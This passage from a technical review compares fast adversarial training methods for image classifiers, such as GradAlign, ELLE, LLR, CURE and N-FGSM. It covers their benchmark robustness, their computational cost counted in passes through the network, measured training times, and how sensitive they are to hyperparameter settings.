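| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| Random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% |

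GradAlign ranked 11th of 21 entries on CIFAR-10, 8th of 21 on CIFAR-100 and 12th of 20 on Tiny-ImageNet. It scored higher than N-FGSM in some comparisons and lower in others, but never by more than a point. ELLE was last on CIFAR-10 and 17th on CIFAR-100, but 7th on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was stable and level with N-FGSM. The benchmark does not include CURE, LLR or SORA.

The training recipe mattered more than the choice among the better methods. Averaging the weights added 6 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, while GradAlign and the best one-step method were only 2 points apart. Weight averaging also affects the paper's main conclusion, that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Many surpassed plain PGD training, but when PGD training also used averaged weights, no one-step method beat it on either CIFAR dataset, and LIET's 0.1-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is within the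 variation between runs.

LIET prevents collapse by removing information about the label during training, which fits the idea that FGSM perturbations can reveal the correct class. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET and three other methods that ranked among the top seven on CIFAR-10. They may be better at configuring their own methods than other people's, so the ranking would be more convincing if another group repeated it.

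It is unclear whether NuAT counts as a local-linearity method. NuAT penalizes changes in the network's outputs around an image, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues regard as pushing the network to be locally constant, a special case of local linearity. By that definition, a local-linearity method was the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10, but it was also the least robust entry on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

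ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.5% but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The same networks averaged 47.2% under PGD-50, with a standard deviation of 9 points. These figures imply that at least one run kept less than 18% accuracy under AutoAttack, while every run kept about 35% or more under PGD-50. At least one network therefore had masked gradients, which a linearity penalty should prevent. Selecting networks by their PGD-10 accuracy may have made this worse, because a network with masked gradients can score well against PGD on the validation images.

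## How much training time the methods save

Most of the regularized networks are a few points less robust than PGD-trained ones under AutoAttack, so the case for regularizing depends largely on how much training time it saves. The published savings are hard to compare because some are measured in passes through the network and others in hours, and each is relative to a different version of adversarial training.

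### The work in one training step

A forward pass runs an image through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass to the pixels, which an attack needs, takes about as much arithmetic because it goes through the same layers in reverse. The backward pass for a weight update takes about twice as much, since each layer must also compute the gradient for its own weights. Ordinary training therefore takes as much arithmetic per image as 3 forward passes, and FGSM training takes as much as 5.

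A penalty on input gradients makes the weight update longer. Suppose a network has one input x and one hidden unit, and its score is v·φ(wx), where φ is the activation function and v and w are weights. The input gradient of the score is vwφ′(wx). To update w, training has to know how this gradient changes with w:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big[v\,w\,\varphi'(wx)\big]=v\,\varphi'(wx)+v\,w\,x\,\varphi''(wx)$$

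The first term arises because the backward pass multiplied by w, and the second because w also determined the value wx in the forward pass. Training therefore has to differentiate both passes, which is called double backpropagation. This takes about 4 units for each input gradient in the penalty, compared with 2 for an ordinary loss, and the intermediate results of both passes have to stay in memory.

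These rough counts follow from the published algorithms, with k as the number of search steps in LLR:

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes to the pixels | Weight update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| FGSM | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 23 |
| CURE | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| LLR | k + 2 | k + 1 | 6 | 2k + 9 |
| GradAlign | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| ELLE | 5 | 1 | 8 | 14 |

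By this count, GradAlign should take three times as long as FGSM, which matches the slowdown that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured. For the gradient penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used on ImageNet, the count predicts two thirds of the time of three-step adversarial training, and they measured 63%. ELLE avoids double backpropagation but needs almost as much arithmetic as GradAlign, because it runs three extra images forward and backward through the network.

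### CURE's two backward passes

A CURE step takes about half as much computation as a PGD-10 step, including double backpropagation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported no training times, but they argued that CURE's penalty takes two backward passes while a strong attack takes around ten. This suggests a fivefold saving, but the two passes only compute the gradients and leave out double backpropagation. The adversarially trained networks in their accuracy comparison used seven attack steps, so the saving per training step there was only about 30%.

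Their second argument was that CURE needs just 20 epochs of fine-tuning, whereas adversarial training starts from scratch. This is an advantage for a developer who already has a trained network, but otherwise the time for ordinary training has to be counted too. Fine-tuning also isn't specific to CURE, since the same paper reports that 20 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning made a trained network robust.

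Faster adversarial training soon removed most of the remaining advantage. Twenty epochs of CURE required about 240 units per training image, not counting any pretraining. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with random-start FGSM for 30 epochs, which took about 150 units. Their network was also more robust than the CURE network.

### LLR's fivefold saving

LLR has the most impressive measured saving. Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet for 110 epochs on 128 TPU cores (Google's processors for neural networks), which took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training. The ratio of these times is close to the ratio of the pass counts, which are 13 for LLR with two search steps and 63 for adversarial training with 30 attack steps.

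LLR therefore saves time only by using fewer steps. At the same number of steps, it is slower than PGD training, because its double backpropagation and extra loss take as much computation as three more attack steps. LLR with two steps takes about as much computation as PGD-5 training. The best CIFAR-10 networks used 10 and 15 search steps, equivalent to PGD-13 and PGD-18, so they took more computation than the seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues.

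How much training time LLR saves on ImageNet depends on whether adversarial training needs 30 steps there. Qin and colleagues say that it often needs many steps to avoid gradient masking, but they reported no ImageNet runs with fewer than 30. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained networks gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy when the number of steps rose from 4 to 16. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues' one-step ResNet-50 with smooth activations came within about a point of the 30-step ResNet-152's robust accuracy, although the two were tested against different attacks. If ten steps had been enough for the ResNet-152, LLR would have been less than twice as fast. It would still have been 7 points more robust, provided that training with ten steps didn't produce a more robust network than training with 30.

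### The dispute over two-step training

Researchers also disagreed about whether short attacks can work at all. Qin and colleagues got 0% robust accuracy from two-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 48.4% and suggest two reasons for the difference.

One difference between the experiments is the learning-rate schedule. Qin and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and kept the learning rate at its initial value for the first 100. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a 30-epoch schedule in which the rate rises and then falls. They think this schedule can act like early stopping by ending the run before a collapse.

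The other is how the attack moves. Qin and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every pixel by half the budget in the direction of the gradient's sign, starting from the image itself. The details matter, as their own variants show:

| Start | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 4 | 45.1% |
| Random point | 8 | 48.1% |
| The image | 4 | 48.4% |

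With a random start, two steps of 4 are often too short. A pixel that starts at −8 can only get back to 0, its original value in the image, while one that starts at 0 can reach either edge of the budget. None of these variants collapsed, so the step size alone probably doesn't explain the 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not rerun the longer schedule or the Adam attack to separate the two causes.

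They also argued that their networks were 3 to 4 points more robust than two-step LLR, and that the difference between the attacks was too small to explain the gap. But their own AutoAttack results suggest otherwise. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of FGSM with GradAlign fell from 47.6% to 44.5%, the same as LLR's under the similar Multi-Targeted attack. LLR's network was larger, which usually helps, but its clean accuracy was also higher, at 90.5% compared with 81.0% for GradAlign.

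Two-step LLR worked well but was compared with a weak baseline. Two-step adversarial training takes 7 units and two-step LLR takes 13. Qin and colleagues' four-step adversarial training took 11 units and reached 45.9% with a slightly wider network. LLR may still be the safer choice in long training runs, where two-step adversarial training collapsed.

### Measured times for GradAlign, ELLE and SORA

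Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed 30 epochs of CIFAR-10 training on one A100 GPU. FGSM took 5.1 minutes, ELLE 6.3 and GradAlign 15.9. ELLE took less than half as long as either CURE or the team's simplified version of LLR, which omits the search. ELLE-A was no faster than ELLE, because it still measures the linearity error on every batch.

ELLE's overhead of 24% is far below the 180% that the pass count predicts. The likely reason is that its three extra images can go through the network together. On small images, a modern graphics processor has capacity to spare, so they take little extra time. PGD's steps have to wait for each other. The advantage should shrink on larger images, and it does in the 2026 measurements of Pan and Yao, who trained every method for 100 epochs:

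| Training | CIFAR-10, time | CIFAR-10, memory | Tiny-ImageNet, time | Tiny-ImageNet, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33 min | 1.4 GB | 135 min | 4.6 GB |
| N-FGSM | 32 min | 1.4 GB | 136 min | 4.6 GB |
| ELLE | 49 min | 2.5 GB | 321 min | 8.9 GB |
| GradAlign | 94 min | 2.0 GB | 599 min | 6.8 GB |
| PGD | 116 min | 1.3 GB | 476 min | 4.5 GB |

ELLE took 1.5 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10 but 2.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels. It also used nearly twice as much memory as FGSM on both datasets, and more than GradAlign. A developer who runs out of memory has to use smaller batches or a processor with more memory.

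GradAlign, which is meant to make one-step training work as a replacement for multi-step training, was 19% faster than multi-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 but 26% slower on Tiny-ImageNet. PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training on both datasets. Pan and Yao do not say how many attack steps PGD used, so a ten-step version might have been slower than GradAlign on Tiny-ImageNet as well.

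SORA uses the same passes as FGSM, except that the last backward pass goes through one extra layer. Teymourian and colleagues plotted its time and memory on PathMNIST and describe the overhead as negligible, which is consistent with this small difference.

### The cost of finding the right settings

These times are for a single run. If the penalty's weight is wrong, the run can collapse and the developer has to start again. For GradAlign on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a weight of 0.2 at ε = 8 and 2.0 at ε = 16. On SVHN they used 2.5 and 4.0, so the right weight at ε = 8 was more than 12 times as high as on CIFAR-10. They chose these values on the test sets and interpolated for other budgets. On CIFAR-10 between those two budgets, this gives

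$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=0.2\cdot 10^{(\varepsilon-8)/8}$$

The interpolation worked and never collapsed, so the choice does not always need much care. CURE's penalty was more sensitive to the perturbation budget ε. When it was combined with FGSM, the best weight rose from 700 at ε = 8 to 20,000 at ε = 16.

ELLE's weight seems easier to set. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000 for all their datasets, although they used values as high as 100,000 for some combinations with other methods.

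In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 timings, total training time exceeds that of one PGD run after two GradAlign runs, three ELLE runs or four N-FGSM runs. The fast methods therefore save time only if they work at or near their default settings.

Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for several competing methods and report that none worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the same settings for SORA throughout.

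This is a serious objection to methods that claim to be fast, but it is weaker for ELLE, which nearly matched SORA on PathMNIST with a weight of 4,000. That weight is within the recommended range, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues had already used it for ELLE-A on CIFAR-10.

### Time saved and robustness lost

The table compares each method with adversarial training from the same study, except for CURE, which is compared with results from Mądry and colleagues. Times marked "est." are estimated from pass counts. Robust accuracies are under AutoAttack except for CURE and LLR. The perturbation budget is ε = 8 except for LLR on ImageNet, where ε = 4. The Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures for GradAlign, ELLE and N-FGSM come from Pan and Yao, where the reference is PGD training with weight averaging.

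| Method | Data | Time relative to adversarial training | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 71% per step (est.) | −7.4 |
| LLR, 2 steps | ImageNet | 19% | +7.3 |
| LLR, 10 steps | CIFAR-10 | 126% of PGD-10 (est.) | +2.3 |
| GradAlign | CIFAR-10 | 80% | −2.5 |
| GradAlign | Tiny-ImageNet | 126% | −1.9 |
| ELLE | CIFAR-10 | 42% | −18.0 |
| ELLE | Tiny-ImageNet | 67% | −1.0 |
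| N-FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 28% | −2.7 |
| N-FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet | 29% | −1.0 |
| SORA | CIFAR-10 | 22% (est.) | −2.4 |
| PGD-2 | CIFAR-10 | 30% (est.) | −3.9 |

ELLE's 18-point drop on CIFAR-10 is an average that includes at least one failed run. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own comparison, ELLE dropped 4.2 points and ELLE-A dropped 2.6.

LLR on ImageNet is the only entry that is both much faster and more robust than its baseline, but that baseline is also the most questionable. Among the one-step methods, N-FGSM was faster than GradAlign and ELLE on both datasets and about as robust as the better of the two. The extra training time for a penalty is therefore hard to justify at these budgets unless N-FGSM collapses.

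When N-FGSM fails, adding a second attack step may be a better use of training time than adding a penalty. The second step adds about 40% to the arithmetic of FGSM training, while ELLE adds 180% and GradAlign 200%. On PathMNIST, where N-FGSM failed, two-step PGD (PGD-2) was 5 to 6 points more robust than SORA and ELLE. But at large perturbation budgets, PGD-2 also needed GradAlign to train reliably.
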